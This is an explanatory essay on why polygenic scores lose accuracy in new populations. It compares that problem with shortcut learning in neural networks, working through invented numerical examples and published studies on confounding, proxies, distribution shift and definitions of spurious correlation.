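# Why polygenic scores fail in new populations, and what this teaches about spurious features in neural networks

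## Polygenic scores, population structure and shortcuts in neural networks

A polygenic score is a number, computed from a person's DNA, that predicts a trait such as height, blood pressure or the risk of heart disease. The method comes from plant and animal breeding, and human geneticists now apply it in studies with hundreds of thousands of participants. One proposed medical use is offering more frequent check-ups to people with high-risk scores. The scores tend to predict best in people who resemble the participants in the study used to build them, and often do much worse in everyone else.

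Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, can fail in a similar way. A network may do very well on data like its training data because it relies on an incidental regularity there, then do badly on data that lack it. Geneticists have worked on their version of the problem for decades and have developed methods to diagnose and correct it. Whether those methods would help with networks depends on how similar the two failures are, and judging that takes a little background in both fields.

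### From variants to a score

Most of the genome is the same in everyone. A variant is a place where people differ, and its alternative forms are called alleles. For example, some chromosomes might have the letter A where others have G. People have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, except for the sex chromosomes. Geneticists pick one of the two alleles to count, and each person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of it. Nearly everything that follows uses these counts.

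Traits like height depend on thousands of variants, most with a very small effect, and on diet, illness and much else besides. To find the variants, geneticists run a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They take a large sample of people, measure the trait, and fit a simple regression for one variant at a time:

y = μ + βx + e

Here y is a person's trait value, x is the allele count, μ is the average trait value for people with no copies, and e is everything the variant does not account for. The slope β is the average difference in the trait per extra copy. Testing millions of variants this way produces many false positives by chance, so researchers usually accept an association only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no association) is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2021), in *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics*, trace that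 threshold to the assumption that the genome contains roughly a million independent places to test.

A polygenic score puts the estimated slopes to work. For each variant, multiply the estimated effect by the person's allele count, then add up the results:

score = β̂₁x₁ + β̂₂x₂ + … + β̂ₘxₘ

The hats mean the effects are estimates from a GWAS, and m is the number of variants. Here is an invented example of a three-variant height score for two people, Ana and Ben.

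| Variant | Estimated effect per copy | Ana's copies | Ana's contribution | Ben's copies | Ben's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 cm | 2 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.3 cm | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| C | +0.2 cm | 0 | 0 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Score | | | +0.7 cm | | +0.1 cm |

These scores predict that Ana will be 0.6 cm taller than Ben, other things being equal. Real scores work the same way, usually after an adjustment for the correlation between neighbouring variants, and some have weights for millions of variants. Many of those variants would not pass the GWAS threshold on their own. Including them improves prediction, but Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) point out in *Population Genetics* that a bias too small to notice in any one effect can become large when thousands of effects are added together.

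### Structure in the genome

Such a bias could arise because the regression measures only whether an allele and a trait are correlated in a particular sample, not why. In human populations, two common causes of such correlations have nothing to do with the variant's own biology.

One is linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants, mostly between neighbours on a chromosome. Parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so alleles that sit close together tend to stay together for many generations. Suppose variant B in the table has no effect on height but its neighbour does, and people who have one allele usually have the other. B will still show an association in the GWAS and get a weight in the score, and it will predict height quite well as long as the two alleles remain correlated. In a population with a different history, the correlation may be weaker, and then the weight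 on B is wrong for that population even though nobody made a mistake in estimating it.

The other reason involves population structure, which is systematic differences in allele frequency between groups of people. These differences exist within countries as well as between continents. Pirinen (2019) gives the example of Finland in the lecture notes *GWAS 6*. Allele frequencies there change markedly from west to east, and average height differs by about 1.5 cm between the two sides. Some of the height difference may well be genetic, but any variant that is more common on one side will look associated with height in a Finnish sample, whether or not it has any effect.

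Geneticists usually measure population structure with principal components, which are computed from a table with a row for each person, a column for each variant and an allele count in each cell. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that varies most across people. The second is the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Variants whose allele frequencies differ between groups have correlated counts across people, so the leading components generally follow ancestry.

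Principal components can also measure how far a person is genetically from a GWAS sample. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the first 40 components to calculate each person's distance from the centre of a GWAS sample drawn from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. They scaled the distances so that the GWAS participants averaged 1. A reference group of Utah residents of northern and western European descent then averaged 0.5, Han Chinese people in Beijing 101.6, and Yoruba people in Ibadan, Nigeria, 193.0. The people outside the GWAS sample were spread along a continuum, with clusters, so labels such as "European" or "East Asian" divide it where there are no sharp boundaries.

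### The chopsticks example

In 1994 Eric Lander and Nicholas Schork imagined a geneticist looking for genes that influence chopstick use in San Francisco. The geneticist finds an association with HLA-A1, an immune-system allele. The allele has no effect on chopstick use, but it is more common among Asian residents, who are also more likely to have grown up using chopsticks. Barton and colleagues extend the example to a modern GWAS. They note that a worldwide study of chopstick use would mostly pick out variants whose frequency happens to differ between East Asia and everywhere else.

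A made-up example shows how pooling two groups can produce the association. In one group of 500 people, 90% use chopsticks well and 40% carry the allele. In another group of 500, the figures are 30% and 10%. Within each group, carriers and non-carriers are equally skilled. The pooled sample has 250 carriers, 200 from the first group and 50 from the second. Of these carriers, 195 (180 plus 15) are skilled, or 78%. Of the 750 non-carriers, 405 are skilled, or 54%. The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from pooling the groups.

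This is stratification: confounding that arises when population structure goes together with other causes of the trait. It is hard to avoid in people because, as Brandes and colleagues explain, the family and population someone is born into shape both the genes they inherit and the conditions they grow up in. Pirinen puts the idea in terms of the regression. Add a third variable z, such as where a person lives:

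y = μ + γz + βx + e

For his purposes, z is a confounder if β is zero in this equation but stops being zero when z is left out.

Pirinen illustrated this by simulating 1,000 people along a line from Turku in south-west Finland to Kajaani in the east. He gave them 1,000 variants whose frequencies changed along the line. The trait also rose with location, but no variant affected it. The median p-value should therefore have been 0.5, but it was 0.12, and many variants looked strongly associated with the trait. When he gave one variant a real effect, the false associations hid it. Adding location to the regression raised the median to 0.48. He could do this because the confounder in a simulation is known exactly. With real data, researchers usually use principal components instead, and they cannot be certain that these capture everything that matters.

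A score's portability is how well it keeps its accuracy in people who differ from the GWAS sample. In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy as the share of the variation in a trait that the score explains on top of the principal components. They tested scores built on people of European ancestry for 47 traits in the UK Biobank. Accuracy averaged 28% of its European level in people of African ancestry, 31% in those of East Asian ancestry and 54% in those of South Asian ancestry.

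### What a neural network learns

A neural network uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the word "cow". The arithmetic contains many adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired answers, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The trained network keeps the weights that made the error small on those examples. Like the GWAS regression, this procedure does not account for why an input and an answer go together.

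The arithmetic comes in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its input. For any given image, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and that list is an internal representation of the image. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns, later ones to more abstract ones. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes, and adopts a common working assumption about how the encoding works:

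a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

The activations a(x) for an input x are a sum over features. Each φ is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present. The formula is much like the one for a polygenic score, but a geneticist starts with a list of variants, whereas a network learns both the features and their directions during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they are. The formula is also a hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the more basic idea, that activations encode features which later layers combine, among the field's informal assumptions that still need a firm foundation.

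Developers normally check a network on examples held back from training. If they split the data at random, the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same sources, mix of cases and accidental regularities. The test therefore can't show how the network will perform under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data people later use it on. For much the same reason, testing a polygenic score on more people from the original population won't show how well it works in other populations.

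### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that many puzzling failures of neural networks were instances of one problem, shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, but fails when the data shift in a way the intended rule would have handled.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, so it had been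 using position. Nothing in the training images made this the wrong rule, although a person would call it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the "intended" solution depends on what the people involved had in mind.

Two of the real cases they collected are close to the genetic problem. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise cows at the beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow" in the training photographs. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could use that to guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. The hospital corresponds to ancestry in the chopsticks study, and the metal token corresponds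 to HLA-A1.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut more precisely. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides in training, but adds none in use. A predictor has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part. This definition covers a cue that becomes useless, but a cue can also reverse and point to the wrong answer, which is worse.

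Pathologists cut, stain and scan tissue differently from one hospital to the next, and neural networks still learn these differences. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 networks for reading tissue images on a benchmark of 20,400 small image tiles. They classified each tile by a vote among the tiles with the most similar representations. The representations encoded a tile's hospital about as clearly as whether its tissue was tumour or normal. Across the networks, accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 for the hospital and from 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour against normal tissue, where 1 is perfect.

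That alone does not establish a shortcut, because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions, information can be readable in a representation without the final prediction relying on it. Grisi and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on the representations while strengthening the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training set. Performance fell, and it generally fell most for the networks whose representations grouped tiles by hospital more than by tissue (a rank correlation of 0.88 on this benchmark and 0.93 on two others). This is decent evidence that classifiers will use the hospital when it helps in training. However, the researchers engineered the correlation between hospital and diagnosis, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary hospital data contain one that strong.

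### The two problems side by side

A GWAS and a training run both fit weights to correlations in a sample that nobody randomised. Nobody assigned alleles to people regardless of where they lived, or tumours to hospitals regardless of their scanners. Barton and colleagues think this lack of randomisation matters most in the genetic case. Breeders have had great success with the same statistics, but they work with large pedigrees, well-controlled conditions and short-term predictions. Studies of natural human populations have no such control. Geneticists have a partial substitute, because siblings randomly inherit different alleles from the same parents. Machine-learning researchers can often edit an input directly and run it again, which geneticists cannot do.

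One large difference affects almost every method that might move from one field to the other. A polygenic score is a linear sum over known inputs, while a neural network builds its own features. A geneticist who distrusts variant C in the table can delete it, which lowers Ben's score by 0.4 cm, leaves Ana's unchanged, and has no other effect. None of the networks that Grisi and colleagues tested has an input labelled "hospital". The networks get that information from faint differences in colour and texture across thousands of pixels, which their layers combine in ways that no one specified, so anyone who wants to remove it has to find it first.

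## Telling apart four reasons why a predictor fails on new data

Removing a suspect feature helps only if a bad feature caused the failure, and a predictor can lose accuracy even when all its features are sound. Four reasons for failure are worth separating because they call for different remedies. The predictor may rely on a confounded feature, or on a proxy for a real cause. A feature that affects the outcome may also vary less in the new population, or have a different effect there. Real failures usually involve more than one of these reasons, but each is easier to recognise alone, in an invented example with a single feature.

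The examples use two measures of accuracy. R² is the share of variation in the outcome that a prediction explains, computed here as the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better. The two measures sometimes conflict, which helps in telling the four reasons apart.

### A confounded feature

Suppose a GWAS draws half its participants from the north of a country and half from the south. An allele with no effect on the trait occurs in 20% of northerners and 80% of southerners. Southerners average 1 unit higher on the trait because of their diet, and the trait's variance within each region is 0.75.

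If the northern average is 0 and the southern average is 1, carriers average 0.8 because four-fifths of them are southerners, and non-carriers average 0.2 because only a fifth of them are. A regression of the trait on whether the allele is present therefore has a slope of 0.6. The trait's total variance is 1, including 0.25 from the gap between regions. The variance of the allele indicator is also 0.25, so the allele explains 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09 of the trait's variance, an R² of 9%. Within either region, the slope and R² are both zero.

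Suppose the diets switch, so that northerners average 1 unit higher. The slope becomes −0.6, and a score that still uses +0.6 ranks people the wrong way round. R² is still 9%, because squaring a correlation removes its sign, but the mean squared error rises from 0.91 to 1.27, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting the average for everyone.

The same arithmetic would apply to the pneumonia network if the metal token were visible on 20% of one hospital's scans and 80% of another's, and severity ratings averaged 1 unit higher at the second hospital.

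### A proxy feature

A proxy has no effect of its own, but it is correlated with something the predictor should use. Suppose a causal variant has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait, so it would explain 25% of the variation if the GWAS had measured it. The GWAS instead measured a neighbouring variant, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant and no other connection to the trait. Correlations along such a chain multiply, so the neighbour has a correlation of 0.45 with the trait and explains about 20% of the variation.

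In another population, linkage disequilibrium between the two variants is weaker, and their correlation is only 0.4. The neighbour's correlation with the trait falls to 0.20 and its R² to 4%, although the causal variant still explains 25% of the variance. If every variable has a variance of 1, the score still gives the neighbour a weight of 0.45, when the right weight is now 0.20. Its mean squared error is 1.02, slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone.

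Grass plays this part in the cow example. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of the other's. Grass is a good sign of a cow in both, but only because cows usually stand on it. The link can also fail when there is grass but no animal. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

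Confounded features and proxies both have no effect on the outcome themselves but correlate with something that does. They differ in whether the predictor should pick up that cause. A height score should pick up alleles that affect height, so a variant that correlates with one of them is a tolerable proxy, while a variant that predicts height only because it correlates with diet is confounded.

In *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, Veller and Coop (2024) write a variant's slope in a GWAS as a sum of contributions from nearby causal variants, causal variants elsewhere in the genome, relatives' alleles that shape a person's upbringing, and the environment. They treat only the nearby contribution as the effect of interest and the rest as confounding, even though the distant variants are also genetic causes. Distant variants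 can affect the slope because population structure can correlate alleles even on different chromosomes, and so can the tendency of people with similar traits to have children together. Veller and Coop draw the line between nearby and distant variants at tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of DNA letters, and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Less variation

Suppose an allele has the same effect everywhere and the GWAS estimated that effect correctly. In the GWAS population, the allele has a frequency of 50% and explains 10% of the variation in the trait. If a person's two copies are independent, the variance of the allele count is 2p(1 − p), where p is the frequency. The variance is 0.5 at a frequency of 50% but only 0.095 at 5%.

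If we scale the trait so that its variance in the GWAS population is 1, the allele contributes 0.1 and everything else contributes 0.9. In a population where the allele's frequency is 5%, its contribution shrinks to 0.019. R² is then 0.019/0.919, or about 2%.

R² falls here because people in the new population differ less in the part of the trait that the allele can predict. The predictions are equally accurate in absolute terms, with a mean squared error of 0.9 in both populations. No feature is spurious, and removing the allele would make the predictions worse.

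The same thing would happen to a network that predicts house prices from photographs and is typically off by £50,000. In a city where its predictions have a standard deviation of £100,000, its R² could be 80%. On an estate of similar houses, where the standard deviation is £25,000, the same errors would give an R² of 20%.

### A changed effect

Finally, a feature may be a real cause whose effect differs between populations. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and a slope of 0.5, and the rest of the trait has a variance of 0.75. The feature then explains 25% of the trait's variance. If the slope halves to 0.25 in the new population, the feature explains 0.0625 of a total variance of 0.8125, or about 8%. A score that keeps the old slope is no better there than predicting the average for everyone, since both have a mean squared error of 0.8125.

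Woodward and Kendler (2023), in *Polygene Risk Scores*, discuss an old thought experiment about a society that underfeeds red-haired children and keeps them out of good schools. In that society, alleles for red hair cause lower educational attainment. A child given different alleles at conception would do better at school, even if the society stayed the same. The effect disappears once the discrimination ends. Huntington's disease is at the other extreme, because enough repeats in one gene will eventually cause it whatever the person's other genes and surroundings.

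A network might be trained to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, an example used in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). Longer, more detailed reviews may really be more helpful, but the extra detail might help only half as much on a site where most people skim on their phones.

### Two further sources of misleading correlations

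*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) separates confounding from two other ways a misleading correlation can arise. In one, the outcome causes the feature. For example, a skin-cancer network described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. A GWAS is largely safe from this problem because a trait does not change the DNA a person inherited.

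The other is selection, where both the feature and the outcome affect which cases enter the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films get that many only when they are excellent, but most romantic comedies do, genre will correlate with rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general. A GWAS can have this problem if an allele and a trait both influence who volunteers. Veitch and colleagues show that a training penalty suited to confounding can fail, or discard useful information, when selection is the cause.

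### Which tests reveal which reason

Any of these reasons could explain a fall in accuracy on new data, so telling them apart requires other tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe several that go beyond checking accuracy on ordinary held-out data. Stratified tests measure accuracy separately within subgroups. Shifted tests measure average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Contrastive tests change one thing about an input and check how the output changes. The table shows how these tests, and some simpler ones, apply to the worked examples.

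| Test | Confounded feature | Proxy feature | Less variation | Changed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure R² in the new population | 9%, but with the sign reversed | 20% → 4% | 10% → 2% | 25% → 8% |
| Compare siblings in the training population | Slope 0.6 → 0 | Slope stays about 0.45 | Slope stays 0.45 | Slope stays 0.5 |
| Compare the feature's variance in the two populations | No change | No change | 0.5 → 0.095 | No change |
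| Re-estimate the feature's slope in the new population | 0.6 → −0.6 | 0.45 → 0.20 | Stays 0.45 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| Re-estimate the slope of the causal variant | There is none | Stays 0.5 | Stays 0.45 | 0.5 → 0.25 |
| Edit only this feature of an input (networks) | Output changes, but shouldn't | Output changes, but shouldn't | Output changes, as it should | Output changes, as it should |

Comparing siblings exposes only the confounded feature. Siblings usually grow up in the same region on much the same diet, so the one who carries the allele has no advantage over the one who doesn't. A proxy still predicts differences between siblings, because siblings who differ at one variant usually differ at its close neighbours too. Veller and Coop's formula for family-based estimates multiplies the contribution of any other variant by 1 − 2c, where c is the chance that the two variants separate when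 a parent passes on chromosomes. This factor is near 1 for close neighbours, where c is near 0, and falls to 0 for variants on different chromosomes, where c is 0.5.

The sibling comparison also cannot detect less variation or a changed effect in the new population. In both cases the slopes are correct in the training population, and a comparison confined to that population cannot show how another one differs. A score can therefore pass a sibling test and still predict badly elsewhere, so bad predictions elsewhere are not evidence that the score was confounded.

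The same limits apply to networks when researchers match cases that already exist. Comparing scans from one hospital removes the differences between hospitals that made the token predictive, but comparing photographs from one country leaves grass about as good a sign of cows as before. Editing the input is more powerful because it can separate features that occur together. If replacing the grass with sand while leaving the cow alone changes the output, the network was relying on the grass. The edit doesn't show whether the grass was a confounded feature or a proxy, and it is useful only if someone knows how the network should respond.

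That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast the words "Titanic" and "not" in a film review. Replacing "Titanic" with another title shouldn't change whether the review is judged positive, but removing "not" often should. A model whose output changes when "not" is removed is therefore not necessarily at fault.

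For features like "not", researchers often build test sets in which the feature is present but the usual answer is wrong. Joshi and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how the set is built. They tested whether a language model, RoBERTa-large, could tell if one sentence follows from another. In the pairs they used, the two sentences shared most of their words, but the second did not follow from the first. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from the same collection as its training data and 56.2% on a purpose-built set. The purpose-built pairs also contained grammar that was rare in training, so word overlap may explain only part of the gap.

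Another approach starts from the change in average error. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard split:

new error − old error = covariate shift + outcome shift

Covariate shift is the part of the rise in error due to a different mix of inputs, with the relationship between inputs and outcome unchanged. Outcome shift is the part due to a change in that relationship. In the worked examples, the mean squared error rises by 0.36 for the confounded feature, 0.23 for the proxy and 0.06 for the changed effect. All of this is outcome shift, because the same feature value now goes with a different average outcome. With less variation, the error doesn't rise, so there is nothing to split. The formula therefore separates less variation from the other three reasons, but telling those three apart takes outside information, such as sibling data or knowledge of the causal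 variant. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) further divides the covariate part in two, but notes that the boundary between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Much writing on shortcuts uses one word for both confounded features and proxies. Geirhos and colleagues call both the hospital token and the grass "shortcuts". In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call both image backgrounds and metal tokens spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the informal use of all three terms in its title for the same problem. Its own causal diagram makes a bird's appearance the "confounder" that links its habitat to its label, which treats a proxy as a case of confounding. In genetics, Woodward and Kendler similarly describe both linkage disequilibrium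 and stratification as sources of confounding. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature as of May 2026.

The definitions on offer mostly belong to two families. Causal definitions follow ordinary statistical usage, in which a correlation is spurious if changing one variable would not change the other. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) calls a feature non-spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the correct label, as adding a dog's face would. Veitch and colleagues define the corresponding property of a predictor, counterfactual invariance:

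f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here f is the predictor, z is something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a cuisine in a restaurant review, and X(z) is the input as it would have been with that value of z. The prediction must be the same for every value of z.

Causal definitions of spuriousness can be very strict. Joshi and colleagues measure a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus the probability that adding it would produce the label. They admit that this arguably makes every feature in language spurious to some degree, since context can change the effect of almost any word. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) disputes a similar claim that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Some reviewers might dislike pizza, but it's hard to imagine a group that would use "amazing"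 as a complaint.

Invariance-based definitions look at stability instead. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious if we don't expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. They illustrate this with a chain in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + noise

x₁ and the noise in y each have a variance of 10 in one data source and 20 in another. The noise in x₂ has a variance of 1 in both. Regressing y on x₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in both sources. Regressing y on x₂ alone gives a slope of 0.95 in the first source and 0.98 in the second. When both variables are included, the slope on x₁ is 0.09 in the first source and 0.05 in the second. Only the regression on x₁ alone is stable across the sources, and x₁ is the cause of y. An ordinary regression on the pooled data would put most of its weight on x₂, because x₂ is the better predictor in both sources.

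The two families of definitions agree in this example, but they can disagree in others. Red-hair alleles in the thought experiment are causal and unstable, so they are spurious only by the invariance definition. Woodward and Kendler explicitly keep instability separate from spuriousness. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the opposite case, a correlation that is stable but not causal. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but brightness predicts the tides and will go on doing so. Eisenstein partly reconciles the definitions by arguing that complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, that a change of setting usually alters only a few of them, and that non-causal correlations are especially likely to break as a result. That is a sensible expectation, but it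 doesn't make the definitions equivalent.

Some definitions fit neither family. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* requires a spurious feature to add no information in use, which would exclude the proxy in the worked example because it still explains 4%. Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, but elsewhere describe spurious correlations as ones that tend to change when the data shift. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% appealed to causality. More common criteria were whether a correlation generalises (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or would be used by a person (18%), and some papers used more than one.

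### Why spuriousness depends on use

In a new sample from the same two regions, the allele in the southern diet example will again explain 9% of the variation, so it works as well as before for a rough guess about people from that mixture. Veller and Coop use the terms "bias" and "confounding" because they want to know what each variant does, and they note that the terms may be less appropriate for other purposes, such as prediction.

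The allele is useless for ranking people within the south, and it would mislead a biologist looking for genes to study. Even for predicting across the two regions, it is a poor choice if we know where people live, because location alone would explain 25%.

According to Woodward and Kendler, a good polygenic score predicts because it tracks genetic causes, even if few of its variants are themselves causal. A proxy variant meets that standard as long as it remains in linkage disequilibrium with a causal variant, but a confounded feature does not. For most genetic purposes, this distinction seems more useful than the one between causal and non-causal variants, which would rule out most of the variants in a typical score.

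Similar judgements come up with networks. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts must decide for their own application whether a dependence is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the background of a bird photograph is a distraction if the task is to recognise the bird by its features, but is the relevant part if the task is to classify it by habitat. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that people use context too, and counts a background cue as harmful when it alone is enough to make a network report an object that isn't there. The ink marks around skin lesions might help someone sort an archive of cases that doctors had already examined, but they are no use in a network meant to inform the doctor's judgement.

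Bell and Wang argue that no feature works everywhere, because any given correlation will fail in some possible datasets. Developers therefore have to decide which changes to guard against, and doing so can lower accuracy on data like the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues measured this trade-off with classifiers for book reviews, news articles and film plots. They built in shortcuts whose reliability differed between two data sources; some, for example, agreed with the label 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. They then trained the classifiers with a method from Arjovsky and colleagues that penalises relationships which vary between sources. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on data like the training data, and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut was reversed. A complete reversal is about as harsh as a test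 can be, so milder shifts would probably bring smaller gains. If a developer will only use the classifier on the original sources, the method lowers accuracy without any benefit.

A correlation can also be stable but unwanted. Minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so, as Bell and Wang point out, mentions of them predict toxic comments. A filter that uses this correlation may score well on new data, but it will also flag harmless posts by and about those groups. Swapping one group's name for another in a test sentence would show whether the filter relies on the mention, but whether it should depends on the filter's purpose.

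## Measuring how accuracy changes with distance from the training data

The worked examples compared the training population with a single new one. But people and inputs differ from the training data by varying amounts, and a single accuracy figure for "the new population" averages over them. Geneticists therefore also measure how far each person outside the GWAS sample is from that sample, and plot the score's accuracy against this distance. They can measure accuracy in bins of people at similar distances, or for each person separately. The choice matters a great deal. In some studies distance predicted accuracy almost perfectly, and in another it barely predicted it.

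### Computing the distance

To get the distances mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues treated the 40 principal components like map coordinates and measured from the centre of the GWAS sample:

distance = √[w₁(x₁ − c₁)² + w₂(x₂ − c₂)² + … + w₄₀(x₄₀ − c₄₀)²]

Here x₁ is the person's position on the first component, c₁ is the GWAS participants' average position on it, and w₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for components along which people vary more. Suppose there are two components, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the participants' average is (0, 0). Someone at (3, 4) is √(0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 16) ≈ 3.2 units from the average. Someone at (4, 3) is about 3.8 units away, because more of that person's difference is along the first component, which has the larger weight.

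F_ST, a more traditional measure of genetic divergence, is slow to compute for hundreds of thousands of individuals. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 10,000 people and found that its correlation with their own measure was above 0.98, although the match was looser at intermediate distances. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) used an unweighted distance with 20 components and found no improvement beyond 15.

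Both versions summarise the whole genome, but a polygenic score uses only particular variants. Two people can be equally far from the GWAS sample overall, yet one can differ from it much more than the other at the variants that matter for a trait.

### Accuracy by bin and by person

Wang and colleagues ran a GWAS for each of 15 traits, including height, weight and several blood measurements, in 336,923 genetically similar UK Biobank participants who had described themselves as white and British. The test sample was 69,500 other participants, of whom 38,992 were within 10 units of the centre and the rest were up to 199.6 units away.

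For the group analysis, the researchers sorted the test sample by distance into 250 bins of 278 people. In each bin they predicted the trait from age, sex and a few other variables, then did so again with the score added, and calculated:

partial R² = (error without score − error with score) / error without score

The errors are sums of squared differences between predicted and actual values. In the individual analysis, each person's error is the squared difference between their trait, adjusted for the same kinds of variables, and the value predicted from the score.

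For height, accuracy fell almost steadily with distance in both plots. But when Wang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to the individual errors, distance explained only 0.51% of the variance in those errors.

R² can drop sharply with distance from the GWAS sample even if distance explains very little of the variation in individual squared errors. Suppose half of a sample is near the GWAS sample and half is far away, and height has a variance of 1 in both halves. The score's R² is 20% in the near half and 4% in the far half, so the mean squared errors are 0.80 and 0.96. If the errors follow a bell curve, knowing which half someone is in explains about 0.4% of the variance in squared error. In either half, some people are close to their predicted height and others are far from it, and this variation is much larger than the difference between the halves.

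The 0.51% shows that knowing someone's distance barely helps in guessing how wrong their score will be, but distance may still be important for accuracy.

Comparing genetic distance with other predictors of individual error is more informative, because the same noise affects them all. The Townsend index, a measure of material deprivation, explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variance in squared error across traits. For most traits, this was more than genetic distance explained. Average error rose steadily with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits. Ancestry and social conditions can be correlated, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either, but they are evidence against treating genetic distance as the main determinant of whether a score will work for someone.

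The shape of the trend also depended on the trait. For weight and body fat percentage, accuracy peaked at intermediate distances. For traits based on white blood cells, R² dropped almost to zero a short distance from the GWAS sample. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the effects of the variants in each score, using only test participants within 10 units of the centre. For the count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the variants changed sign, so an allele that had seemed to raise the count now seemed to lower it, or the reverse. A smaller sample will flip some signs by chance, but for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability, only 9.6% changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that natural selection on the immune system is the cause, but they have not yet tested this directly.

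### Why other studies found a much closer link

Ding and colleagues built scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in the UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. The correlation between a patient's genetic distance and the score's accuracy for that patient averaged −0.95 across the traits. Both studies describe their results as individual accuracy, but they calculated different quantities.

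Ding and colleagues started from a patient's genetic value, which is what the score would be if we knew the true effect of every variant. A GWAS leaves a range of plausible effects, and each plausible set of effects gives the patient a slightly different genetic value. Individual accuracy is then:

accuracy = 1 − (uncertainty in this patient's genetic value) / (variance of genetic values)

If genetic values have a variance of 1 and the plausible genetic values for one patient have a variance of 0.3, the accuracy for that patient is 0.7. This calculation doesn't use the patient's actual height or blood count. Patients whose genomes are unlike those in the GWAS have a wider range of plausible values, so the score is less accurate for them.

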